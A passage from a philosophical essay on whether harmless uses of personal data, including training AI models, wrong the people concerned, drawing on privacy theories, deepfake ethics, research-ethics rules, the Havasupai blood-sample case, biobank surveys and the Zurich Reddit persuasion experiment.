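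Many people will still feel that perfect voyeurism is wrong, and Doyle acknowledges that the intuition is stubborn. Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, can explain this by saying that spying usually harms people, so we learn a rule against it, and breaking the rule still feels wrong in the rare case where it does no harm. If this is right, our discomfort comes from having learned a good rule and doesn't show that this voyeur has wronged anyone.

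The consequentialist can also use the rule to argue that the nap is wrong. Edwards gives the example of an expert who speeds on a deserted road. If the law banned only dangerous driving, novices who thought they were experts would keep speeding. A ban on all speeding may prevent more harm, and if it is justified, even the expert acts wrongly by breaking it. Edwards similarly compares a world that bans all trespass with one that bans only harmful trespass. In the second world, more people would let themselves into houses, and some would find the owner at home. Other people would spend money on locks or enjoy their homes less. Edwards adds that even a careful napper arguably creates a small risk, with little or no justification.

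The same comparison applies to training. If companies could train on private messages against their users' wishes whenever this was harmless, some would misjudge what their models retained, and users would become more guarded. A general rule against such training would probably prevent harm, but a similar rule for public advice about taps would prevent very little.

But a rule of this kind gives the wrong reason for the victim's complaint. If the napper acts wrongly only because trespassers in general do harm, it is unclear why he owes an apology to you in particular. Edwards quotes Hamish Stewart's objection that justifying a law against rape in this way "fails to take the individual victim seriously". *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) treats harm and personal sovereignty as complementary, with neither taking priority. That seems reasonable as a view of the law, since lawmakers need to consider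 the effects of rules as well as the claims of individuals.

We might also ask why we should keep to the rule when we know that breaking it will do no harm. Ripstein borrows John Rawls's distinction between two ways of thinking about rules. If a rule merely summarises what usually works best, we should break it when we can see that something else works better. But the benefits may instead justify a practice whose members follow its rules without exception, as Hume thought they did for property. On that view, doing no harm this time does not excuse the napper, even though the point of the practice is to make people's lives go better.

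The voyeur's attitude might also be at fault. In *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong*, Draeger (2011) finds voyeurism troubling even without harm or deceit, because people can use social conventions to show disrespect for others. This account fits voyeurism better than training, in which usually nobody looks at the text. The company could have trained on the tap post without anyone there reading it. Disrespect is easier to see when the company asks a user what she wants and then overrides her wishes.

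### Do people really judge harmless acts wrong?

All these accounts rely on the intuition that the nap is a wrong. If people have that intuition only because they secretly imagine some harm, the intuition is weak evidence against premise (1). Psychologists have tested whether people condemn acts that they accept are harmless, but mostly using violations of sexual and religious taboos.

In the best-known experiment, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) used a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer argued against each objection participants raised, for instance by pointing out that no harm was done. The share of participants who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% to 32%. Some of the others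 said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt calls this "moral dumbfounding" and takes it to show that the judgement comes from a flash of revulsion, not from reasons.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked whether people believed the story. In one study, 24 undergraduates rated how believable its claims were from 0 to 100. They tended to believe that the siblings would keep the secret, but tended not to believe that the sex was harmless. A second study showed that people with good reasons for their view could be manoeuvred into seeming to have none, and that they later took this back. When Royzman and colleagues allowed for people's beliefs about harm and their other moral standards, the estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

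It is not surprising that the interviewer's assurances didn't work. Royzman and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but their beliefs barely changed. Similarly, when a philosopher tells us that the napper is certain to leave no trace, we may still imagine the owner coming home early.

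In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) report five studies in which people saw victims in supposedly victimless wrongs. Thinking about such wrongs also brought ideas of harm to mind and made people see more suffering. People were more likely to see a victim when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they weren't inventing one afterwards to justify themselves. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray 2017) builds this into a general theory on which people understand wrongdoing as one party harming another who is vulnerable. A rejoinder published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology accuses Gray and his colleagues of a bait-and-switch, in which they support a weak hypothesis, where "harm" covers almost any kind of damage, including to groups and institutions, and then draw conclusions from a stronger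 one.

These experiments give us some reason to be cautious about the nap, but they don't establish premise (1). We may see harm wherever we see wrong but notice the wrong first, in which case harm is not our reason for condemning the act. In earlier work by Royzman and colleagues, participants also often gave reasons unrelated to harm, saying that you are not supposed to have sex with a relative or calling the siblings irresponsible.

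The bigger problem is that Julie and Mark both agreed to what they did. If they acted wrongly, they did not obviously wrong anyone, so it is unsurprising that people struggled to say what was wrong with it. In the nap case, the bed's owner never agreed, and if an interviewer pointed out that the nap did him no harm, he could simply answer that it was his bed. A better experiment would use the nap or a private message, and would ask participants whether the bed's owner or the message's writer deserved an apology.

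The voyeur case is more vulnerable to this evidence than the napper case. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often dumbfounded when they had to justify condemning a harmless but offensive act than a harmful one. They were significantly less often dumbfounded when asked about the character of the person who did it. Defenders of Doyle could say that we rightly think the perfect voyeur is a creep, and mistake this for a wrong to the person he watched. This is harder to say of the napper, because we could imagine him as a tired and otherwise considerate man and still think that he should have asked.

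### What each account requires of a training use

Premise (1) is therefore probably false if harm is defined counterfactually. But most accounts of why it is false also limit which harmless uses of data can wrong someone.

| Account | A training use wrongs someone if |
|---|---|
| Ripstein: authority over what is yours | the data are hers to control, or the developer got them through something that is hers, and she did not permit the use. How much the data affect the model is irrelevant. |
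| Owens: normative interests | she has not consented, and a social convention makes uses of this kind wrong without consent. A broken promise not to train also wrongs her, whether or not she believed it. |
| Taylor: social practices | the use breaks an established practice that people can follow and see others follow. Breaking it need not set back any interest of hers this time. |
| Healey, following Scanlon and Kumar: legitimate expectations | people in her position could reasonably reject a principle that allowed uses of this kind, taking into account what it would cost others to forbid them. |
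| Control as an interest | she had control over this use of the data and an interest in keeping it, and the developer took it from her. The use then harms her, so premise (2) is false and premise (1) may be true. |
| Rules that prevent harm | a rule against all uses of this kind would prevent more harm than a rule against the harmful ones. This makes the use wrong, but it may not explain why it wrongs her in particular. |
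| Doyle's view of voyeurism, applied to data | the use harms her, for instance because the model discloses something private or because she finds out. |

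## Claims of the people whom the data describe

In the earlier example, a woman writes a blog post about her own illness and her brother's. A crawler copies the post and a developer trains a model on it. Nobody at the company reads the post, and the model can't reproduce any of it or reveal that the brother is ill. He never agreed to any of this. He didn't write the words and doesn't own the website, so if the developer has wronged him, it is probably because he has a claim over information about himself.

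### Control and access

*Too Much Info* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt 2020) compares two accounts of the right to privacy. On the control account, others violate your right if and only if they make you lose control, against your will, over access to your personal information. The access account also requires that somebody actually gets the information.

Adam Moore, who defends the control account, imagines someone who looks into your safe with an X-ray device but immediately forgets what he sees because he has no short-term memory. Moore thinks this person still violates your right to privacy, because he has crossed a boundary. The case of a training program that processes a document and retains nothing of it seems much the same.

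In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, by contrast, your neighbour invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. You have lost control over who can look at you, but Thomson thinks he doesn't violate your right to privacy until he points the device at your house. Kevin Macnish, an access theorist, describes a man who leaves his diary in a café for half an hour. A stranger looks after it without opening it, and Macnish thinks the man has lost no privacy.

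To answer Thomson, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish two kinds of control. You lose "republican" control as soon as somebody is able to get at your information, but you lose "negative" control only if somebody tries to and you can't stop them. They hold that only the loss of negative control violates your right, so the neighbour doesn't violate it until he tries to look. They then describe a man who taps his neighbour's phone while the neighbour is away for several months and makes no calls. The man learns nothing, but he seems to have violated his neighbour's right, which the access account can't explain.

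Like the wiretapper, a company that trains on a user's private messages takes them deliberately, but like the inventor, it isn't trying to find out anything about her. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt say that the US National Security Agency (NSA) violated people's rights by storing their data, even if no employee ever looked. This is hard to reconcile with their own test, unless gathering records to be able to look already counts as trying to find something out. The company gathers text to make a model better at prediction. On that reading, training alone does not violate the user's privacy, but the company would violate it if its staff tried to search the corpus for her.

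*Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* (Menges 2020) defends a third view, on which privacy is "source control". You keep your privacy as long as information about you reaches other people only because you let it. Suppose that the NSA has a record showing that Anna emailed her psychotherapist on Friday at noon. Until an employee reads it, Anna can still be the one who tells them about the email. So on this view, training that discloses nothing to anyone does not diminish privacy. Menges adds that the agencies may still have acted illegitimately, because they exposed people to a greater risk, gained power over them and made them feel watched. These complaints can also be made against a developer that keeps a searchable corpus, but they are much weaker if it deletes the corpus and the model has retained nothing.

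The brother has a further problem because he lost control of the information before the crawler arrived. Moore thinks that a couple who fight loudly with their windows open have waived their right against people who overhear. The brother waived nothing, since his sister made the information public, but this gives him a complaint against her. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, think it is obviously wrong to share private information about somebody else. They are less sure about people who share only facts about themselves from which others can infer something about a third person, as when one identical twin shares his DNA profile. They argue that if this violated a duty to the other twin, he would be entitled to use some force to prevent it, which seems excessive in at least some such cases.

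### When the reader is a machine

On the access account, it matters whether a program, and not only a person, can learn something. In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". The legal scholar Daniel Solove quoted this on his blog TeachPrivacy and called the argument startling and troublesome. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied to such arguments that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising is not the most important issue.

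Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, answers Posner with a dilemma. Either the machine understands the data, and breaches your privacy just as a human reader would, or it doesn't, and a person has to finish the analysis and breaches your privacy by doing so. Müller was writing about the search for terrorists, where software produces a list of suspects and an officer has to check it. Training a model doesn't require a person to finish the analysis. The program adjusts the model's weights and moves on to the next window of text, and the product can be ready for sale without anyone having looked at a given post.

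The remaining possibility is that the machine understands. Müller assumed almost everyone agreed that the computers of the time did not, but people now disagree about whether today's do. Even if a finished model understands what its users type, it may not have learned about the brother during training. If the model can't tell anyone that he is ill, and nothing else it does depends on his illness, it is hard to see in what sense it knows he is ill.

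Sattlecker (2022) argues in *Taking Diaries and Analyzing Every Word* that software can gain access in the relevant sense when it is closely integrated with the people who use it, because they and the software then form one extended agent. This is plausible for a spy agency, which uses its software to find things out about particular people. It is less plausible for a developer, because the company, even taken together with its software, knows no more about the brother after training than before.

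Chopra and White, in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, also think it irrelevant that only a program had access to someone's email. They judge a program by what it is able and empowered to do. A program that scans email for viruses and one that reports suspicious messages to the police may read the same words, but only the second should worry the sender. By this test, a training program that does not retain the post does very little to the brother, while a model that can answer questions about him does much more. US courts take a different approach. According to *Algorithms and the Privacy Torts* (2025), a survey of recent cases, they generally accept that algorithms can "act but not see". They accept that an algorithm can intrude on someone, but are more sceptical that showing information to an algorithm counts as making it public.

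### Information that is already public

Neither control nor access gives the brother much of a claim once his sister's post is online. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity may give him more, because it does not treat information as simply private or public. She describes privacy as a right to an appropriate flow of information, and what is appropriate depends on the context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five things that describe a flow:

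1. the data subject, whom the information is about
2. the sender
3. the recipient
4. the type of information
5. the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality.

A flow of information respects contextual integrity only if its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms of transmission all conform to the norms of the context. If a patient tells her doctor about her depression, the flow is appropriate. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient and the terms are wrong. The theory treats public facts in the same way. Your neighbours can all see when you come home, but if one of them logs the times for a year and sells the log to a stranger, that new flow violates the norms of being neighbours.

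When the developer copies the post, the type of information stays the same, but it now goes to a company, which uses it to build a product. Müller gives a similar example of a phone company that stores call records to bill its customers, whose permission doesn't cover any other analysis of the records, even by a machine. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends a more permissive principle, that someone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If Mainz is right, a developer that reads an open web page doesn't violate that right, whatever it infers from the page, whereas on Nissenbaum's view we have to consider what the page was for.

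The norm is hard to identify. When the sister published her post, people expected search engines to copy it, but there may have been no norm about training. Researchers have taken norms from legislation and surveyed people about which flows of information they find appropriate. But people who have never thought about training may not have a settled view of it. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt but lets a new practice replace them if it better serves the values and purposes of the context, so a survey can't settle the question on its own.

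Research on language models often leaves out this part of the theory. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that such research tends to reduce contextual integrity to enforcing rules or preventing leaks of a fixed set of sensitive information. The models in dispute here leak nothing, so they would automatically pass a test based on that approach.

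On the full theory, the answer depends on where the sister discussed her brother's illness. If she had described it in a support group for patients' families, the group would have had a reason to keep companies out, because members are less likely to be frank if they think businesses are collecting what they say. The developer would then break a norm that protects the group, even if nobody read the message. A blog that anyone may read, quote and link to has much looser norms, so the brother's claim against the developer is weak.

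### Authority over one's face

People may have a further claim over photographs of themselves, because others can use the photographs to make them appear to do things. In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) considers someone who uses pictures that a person has put online to make a pornographic deepfake, a synthetic video with that person's likeness. The technology guarantees that the victim will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the video. Kirkpatrick thinks the maker wrongs the victim anyway. He admits that some people don't share this intuition and see the video as an extension of a sexual fantasy, and he offers his account to those who share it.

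A claim to control information can't explain the wrong, since nobody has passed on any information about the victim. Kirkpatrick makes the same point with an example in which somebody remakes a pornographic actor's scene frame by frame, using a body double and the actor's face. Everything the video shows really happened and is already public, but the actor still seems to have a complaint. Kirkpatrick compares this to a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and means to pay, but B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly £50. B wrongs A, even if B dies before cashing it, because only A had the authority to make that payment. The maker of the deepfake similarly takes over a person's authority to decide which performances are theirs.

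This applies Owens's idea that people have an interest in having the power to permit or forbid, so it also faces Healey's objection that counting an act as a wrong doesn't in itself make anyone's life better.

Kirkpatrick accepts that you may, without asking, show your hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, paint a celebrity from a picture or draw a rude cartoon of a politician. In these cases, someone uses their own skill and perception to depict a person. A deepfake instead simulates the person, using their face or voice as raw material for a performance they never gave. Kirkpatrick calls this "algorithmic conscription".

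Some of his remarks seem to apply to training as well as output. He says that we have an interest in deciding whether our biometric data, such as our face and voice, are used as raw material for synthetic performances, and that putting a picture online does not permit every use of it. But he explains the wrong of a deepfake by saying that it attributes to people acts that they did not will. If a developer trains an image generator on the brother's holiday photograph and a hundred million others, and the model cannot produce the brother's face, then it attributes nothing to him.

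It is different if someone trains a model on thirty pictures of one woman to generate her likeness. This training has no other purpose, so it is a step in the forgery, like practising A's signature to forge cheques from A's stolen chequebook. A general model that can produce a celebrity's face on request falls between these cases. On Kirkpatrick's account, the wrong occurs when somebody generates a video of the celebrity, but a developer that knowingly sells this ability may share the blame.

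A person can also have a complaint about an AI's output when nobody trained it on their data. According to *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, an article by the US privacy group EPIC, OpenAI asked the actress Scarlett Johansson in 2023 to be the voice of ChatGPT. She declined, and in 2024 the company released a voice that sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI said that it had used a different actress. If so, it did not conscript Johansson's voice in Kirkpatrick's sense, and any complaint she has is about imitation.

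### Should blame follow the use?

If it is hard to say what training does to a data subject, perhaps we should look at how people use the model afterwards. Cofone, in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, argues that accountability should respond to the uses of data and not only to its collection. Companies can infer far more about people than people disclose. For instance, models trained on online forums learn to predict mental health traits or political views from the way someone writes. People cannot foresee these inferences when they click "I agree". Cofone compares accountability for data use to accountability for driving, where someone who obeys the speed limit may still be liable for an accident if they were negligent. Solove, in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), likewise argues that the law should regulate data according to harm and risk.

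This approach protects people whom rules about data collection miss. Suppose an insurer uses a model to infer from a man's emails that he is depressed, and charges him more. The model can infer this because thousands of other people wrote about their depression online. The man's own data was never in the corpus, so he can't object to the training as a data subject, but he can object to what the insurer did.

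Suppose, however, that a company trains on a user's private message after she has said no, and nobody ever uses the model against her. The approach doesn't cover her case, because there is no harmful use for which the company has to answer. Nor would it hold the undiscovered voyeur responsible. A defender can reply that courts need something they can detect, and that harmless uses nobody knows about are a poor target for regulation. That may be right about the law, but it doesn't show that the user has no complaint.

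Cofone would probably agree that she may have a complaint. He rejects what he calls the "privacy fallacy", the belief that privacy is an important social value but matters only when its loss leads to tangible harm such as identity theft. He thinks that privacy also protects dignity, which includes not being "instrumentalised" through one's data. His examples are companies or governments that use people's data to manipulate them or discriminate against them. If he meant every use of people's data as a means, his view would condemn training on anyone's sentences. The brother's post is not used to manipulate him or discriminate against him, so even on Cofone's view it is unclear that he has a complaint.

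### Health, children and intimate images

A data subject's claim is strongest when several of these accounts support it at once, as they do for health information. Patients usually share this information on strict terms, because they need to be able to tell doctors things that they would not tell an employer. A hospital that gave its patients' notes to a developer would therefore breach their confidence even if the model retained none of the text. The information can also affect a person's job or insurance if it leaks.

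The main problem with using children's data is that the children have usually not waived any claim over it. A parent who posts a video of a toddler's tantrum gives up some of the child's privacy, and the child is too young to object. Parents have to make many decisions for their children, but the fact that they are deciding for someone else is a reason to interpret their permission narrowly. A parent who shares a video with relatives and friends has not obviously agreed to let a company use it to build a product. The child also has longer to live with the consequences if the model later reveals something about them or can imitate them.

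People shown in intimate images have the strongest claim. Kirkpatrick points out that someone may let a partner see a picture without letting the internet see it, and that people who view it without permission take part in the wrong. If a former partner leaked the picture onto the web, a developer that copies it is handling something that should never have left the first recipient. Employees who check the data may also look at the picture, and the model may learn to produce new sexual images. So the person's claim doesn't depend on what the model retains about them.

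These categories are only rough guides. Solove objects to laws that give special protection to listed types of sensitive data, partly because companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. The lists can also misrepresent how sensitive a particular piece of data is. A campaigner who has published her diagnosis to change public opinion has a weak claim against a developer that trains on her article, even though it contains health data. A woman hiding from a violent former husband has a strong claim over her address, which most people give out freely. To judge a particular use, we need to know who was supposed to have the information, on what terms, and what could happen to the person if somebody else got it.

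## What research ethics says about using people's data without asking

Long before AI developers did, medical researchers had to consider whether they need consent to use people's data in harmless ways. A hospital keeps case notes, or blood left over from a test, and years later a scientist wants to study them for an unrelated reason. Many of the patients have moved or died, and the study will not affect the rest. Researchers now have rules about when they need permission in such cases, and some of the reasons for those rules do not depend on harm.

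### Seven reasons for asking

Consent is informed when someone who is capable of deciding understands what they are agreeing to and agrees freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry discusses seven reasons for requiring it: protection, autonomy, the prevention of abuse, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. Most discussions of these reasons focus on surgery and drug trials, and some of the reasons are weaker grounds for requiring consent when the use of someone's data is harmless.

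The simplest reason to ask for consent is protection. Patients usually know their own interests better than a doctor does, and care about them more, so asking them guards against overconfident doctors and ambitious scientists. If a use is harmless, protection supports asking only as part of a general rule, just as a ban on all trespass also covers harmless trespass.

Consent requirements also help to prevent abuse, such as assault, coercion and fraud. This reason applies to a harmless use if it involves deceit, as when a company trains on a user's messages after promising not to, even if she never finds out. It doesn't apply when a developer copies public advice about a leaking tap, because that deceives nobody.

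Trust could explain the wrong in two ways. The first is that patients who learn that doctors experiment on them in secret may stop going to the doctor. This doesn't explain what is wrong with a secret that never gets out and, like other reasons based on preventing harm, it gives the wrong reason for the victim's complaint. The second is that doctors should honour the trust their patients have placed in them. You can betray someone without harming them, so this reason still applies when no one is harmed, but only where there was trust to betray. A patient trusts her hospital, and a user may trust a chatbot company, but the man who explained how to fix the tap had no dealings with the developer and so had placed no trust in it.

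Autonomy, in the sense of living according to your own plans, is harder to apply, because a use that nobody notices doesn't interfere with anyone's plans. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem about a surgeon who experiments on an anaesthetised patient. The surgeon doesn't interfere with anything the patient is doing, yet the experiment is a gross violation of informed consent. Some philosophers answer that autonomy means having the final say within a certain domain. A harmless use can conflict with that kind of autonomy, but we then have to know whether the data fall within the person's domain, which was also the difficulty with Ripstein's account of the napper. Self-ownership has the same difficulty. If people own their bodies, they may still own blood stored in a laboratory freezer, but a sentence on a website was never part of anyone's body.

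Personal integrity concerns our special relation to our bodies. Gerald Dworkin notes that you can move out of a house your architect got wrong, but not out of your body. Thomson adds that touching an unwilling person is worse than touching his shoes, though touching his shoes is still a small transgression, even when he isn't wearing them. If the protection weakens gradually with distance from the body, it might cover a diary or an intimate photograph, but hardly plumbing advice.

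Non-domination is the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. A company that can do what it likes with its users' messages has power over them even if it uses that power harmlessly. But close supervision of the company can also prevent arbitrary control, so non-domination supports oversight as much as it supports asking for consent.

The encyclopedia also separates the duty to ask from the duty to respect a refusal. A busy nurse doesn't owe a patient a long explanation of the tiny risks of a blood test, but may not hold down a patient who says no. Informed consent may therefore be a bundle of requirements, some much stricter than others. The duty to ask weakens as the risk falls, but the duty to respect a refusal seems to weaken much less.

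### When US researchers don't have to ask

In 1979 a US national commission issued the Belmont Report, which names respect for persons as one of three principles of research ethics. This principle requires researchers to treat people as autonomous agents and to protect those whose autonomy is limited. The main US rules that apply the three principles are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), better known as the Common Rule, which covers research that the federal government carries out, funds or regulates.

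Under the Common Rule, researchers who want to reuse stored data or tissue often don't need consent. A study is exempt if the material is publicly available, even if it identifies people. It is also exempt if the researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal who the people are, don't contact them and don't try to identify them. The rule protects only living people.

For other studies, a review board can waive consent if five conditions hold:

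1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no greater chance or degree of harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the study uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use the information in another form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
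5. Where appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

*Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) is a US Food and Drug Administration rule on waivers for minimal-risk clinical studies.

The second condition, that asking must be impracticable, makes sense if people have a claim to be asked that is weak enough to give way when asking would stop the research. If their only claim were against harm, the first condition would be almost enough, and it would be strange to add the second. A sceptic could reply that the second condition is only a safeguard against boards that underestimate risk. The exemptions, however, suggest that people have no claim over the research use of public or anonymous material, or at least none worth regulating.

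The rule is much stricter about refusal. Researchers can ask people for broad consent, which allows them to store identifiable material and use it in future studies described in general terms. If someone refuses, the board cannot waive consent for storing or reusing that person's identifiable material, even if the study is harmless and asking again would be impracticable. This protection doesn't cover material once researchers have removed the person's identity from it.

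Boards are also supposed to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds, such as its effects on public policy. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that samples can lead to stigma for a whole group if researchers remove individuals' names but keep the name of the group. (The same article notes that enough genetic data may identify a person without a name.)

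### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), an Arizona Court of Appeals decision, describes their dispute with Arizona State University in detail, but at that stage of the case the court had to view the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe.

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an ASU anthropologist who had studied the tribe since 1963, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia and got it.

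Researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai between 1990 and 1992. In November 1991 Markow reported that the tribe's genes varied too little to conclude that its diabetes was genetic. Researchers at ASU and elsewhere still kept using the samples, for at least four doctoral dissertations and for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The migration papers conflicted with the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

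The consent form said the samples would be used to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". That wording could cover research on schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covers research on migration. According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, the researchers spoke to the donors only about diabetes and didn't get their written consent. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that all the donors signed the form but believed their blood would be used only for diabetes research.

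In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, went to an ASU student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. She didn't get a clear answer. In May the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from its reservation. The next year the tribe and 52 of its members sued, complaining that researchers had used the blood without consent, passed it to other institutions, published private genetic information and violated the tribe's religious beliefs. Some had become afraid to go to the health clinic. The blood itself also mattered, as Tilousi explained in The State Press' *ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai Tribe over blood samples* (2010), because in their belief system the dead need to be buried with everything that is theirs, including what belongs to the body.

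A trial court threw out both lawsuits because the plaintiffs hadn't given facts to support the sums they demanded, which were $50 million in the tribe's case. The appeals court reversed this in 2008, and the parties settled in April 2010. ASU agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe (Mello and Wolf, 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*), or about $17,000 each if they shared it equally. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) also announced the return of the blood samples, a formal apology, scholarships, and joint efforts to raise money for a clinic and a high school. Markow has denied any wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the donors had been wronged.

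The Havasupai donors' lawyer called theirs a case "in which no physical harm is claimed" (Dissent, 2010, *Lawsuits over Arizona tribe blood samples settled*). *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) says the Havasupai arguably would not have been harmed at all if they hadn't found out about the schizophrenia research. If so, ASU's apology is hard to explain on premise (1), unless it was only for letting them find out. It would make sense if the donors had a claim over what researchers did with their blood.

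Yet the lawsuit was largely about harm. A federal court left the individual members with only their claims for negligence and infliction of emotional distress. Distress comes from finding out, so these claims don't capture what the researchers did to a donor who died in 1995 without knowing about it.

The Havasupai case is strong evidence that people can reasonably object to a harmless use of something they gave for a particular purpose. It is weaker evidence about public data, because the Havasupai gave their blood to people they trusted, for a purpose those people had explained, and the blood had religious meaning for them. The papers also linked a small tribe by name to inbreeding and mental illness, so the research may have harmed the tribe even if no individual was identifiable.

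### What donors would refuse

Surveys suggest that such objections are common among people asked to donate tissue to biobanks, which store it for future research. In June 2014 De Vries and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,599 American adults. They described a biobank in which a committee would review every study and make sure it protected donors' privacy. They asked people whether they would give blanket consent, meaning permission for any study the biobank allowed. Then, for each of seven kinds of research, they asked whether people would still give blanket consent if their sample might be used in that research.

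| What the sample might be used for | Willing to give blanket consent |
|---|---|
| No particular use mentioned | 68% |
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |
| Patents and profits for commercial companies | 55.2% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons, which might involve developing such weapons | 56.5% |
| Finding genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| The evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
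| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |

Of the 1,083 people who first gave blanket consent, 70% withdrew it for at least one of these uses. De Vries and colleagues call the concerns behind such answers non-welfare interests. For example, a woman who thinks abortion is wrong doesn't want to contribute to research on it, even though she doesn't expect the research to hurt her.

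The size of the effect depends on how we count. Most people were still willing in six of the seven cases, and the share who objected to any particular use was much lower than 70%. In an internet survey of 683 Michigan residents by Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner, more than 85% remained willing to donate after reading about research that might raise moral concerns. Some of the scenarios mention harm to other people, such as prejudice against ethnic groups, so not every refusal is an objection to a harmless use.

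Few people who objected were demanding to be asked every time. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 44% of its national sample found blanket consent unacceptable, but 43% also found it unacceptable to ask biobank donors before each study. Only 28% to 35% rejected blanket consent when it came with a warning, a list of uses that donors could rule out, or a chance to withdraw after seeing what the biobank was doing.

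These surveys show what people would agree to, but not that a use they would have refused wrongs them. In the same way, people can object to something their taxes pay for without having a right to have it stopped. The surveys do undermine one excuse for not asking, which is that nobody would mind a harmless use.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments to test how persuasive the comments were. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a second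 model to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and tailored the comments to them.

The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, but the researchers did not, and they told the moderators about the study only afterwards. They defended it as low-risk and said they had checked each comment before posting it. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally, and the researchers decided not to publish.

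Even if no user was worse off, the experiment wasn't much like the harmless uses of data described earlier, because people spent time arguing in good faith with someone who didn't exist. The Common Rule doesn't govern a Swiss university's own research, but if it had applied, the study wouldn't have qualified for the exemption for harmless behavioural research, which excludes deception unless people have agreed in advance to be misled. The researchers would have needed a waiver of consent. They could have argued that asking first would spoil the experiment, but they would also have had to persuade a board that the waiver wouldn't adversely affect the users' rights. No individual user had refused, but the forum had in effect refused for all of them by banning undisclosed AI.

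Some of the comments came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the forum's own successful arguments, which is much closer to ordinary AI training than the rest of the experiment was. The moderators complained mainly about the invented people and the personal targeting. Perhaps users would have objected to the fine-tuning on its own, but deceiving people is a much clearer wrong than learning from their public posts.

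### Is there a duty to let researchers use your data?

Perhaps researchers don't need to ask because people ought to say yes. Peter Singer argued that if you can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond by only muddying your clothes, you must. Philosophers call this a duty of easy rescue. In 2016 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Barbara Sahakian applied it to health records, since research on records can save lives with almost no burden on patients if the records are secure. They argued that patients have a duty to let researchers use their records, and that researchers may use them without consent when the risk is minimal and the research is important.

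But even if you have a duty to do something, it doesn't follow that other people may do it for you without asking. A rich person may have a duty to give to charity, but that doesn't permit the charity to take the money from her account. A defender can reply that some rescues justify taking things, as with John's pie. But that would be a justified infringement, which leaves the patient's claim intact.

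The argument is also weaker when the dataset is large. The child in the pond drowns if you don't pull them out, but a study of a million patients will almost certainly reach the same result without your record. Being one patient among a million makes the use harmless to you, but it also makes your help nearly worthless. The defender has to appeal to fairness instead, and say that everyone should do their share in a rescue that needs many people. This seems plausible for a public health service whose patients all benefit from past research, but less so if a company will own the results and charge the patients for them.

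Finally, the rescue has to be easy for the person whose data is used. Most people lose nothing when a laboratory keeps their blood, but for the Havasupai it meant their dead could not rest. Researchers can't always tell who would mind, which is a reason to let people refuse even if they have a duty to help.

### How far the comparison with AI training goes

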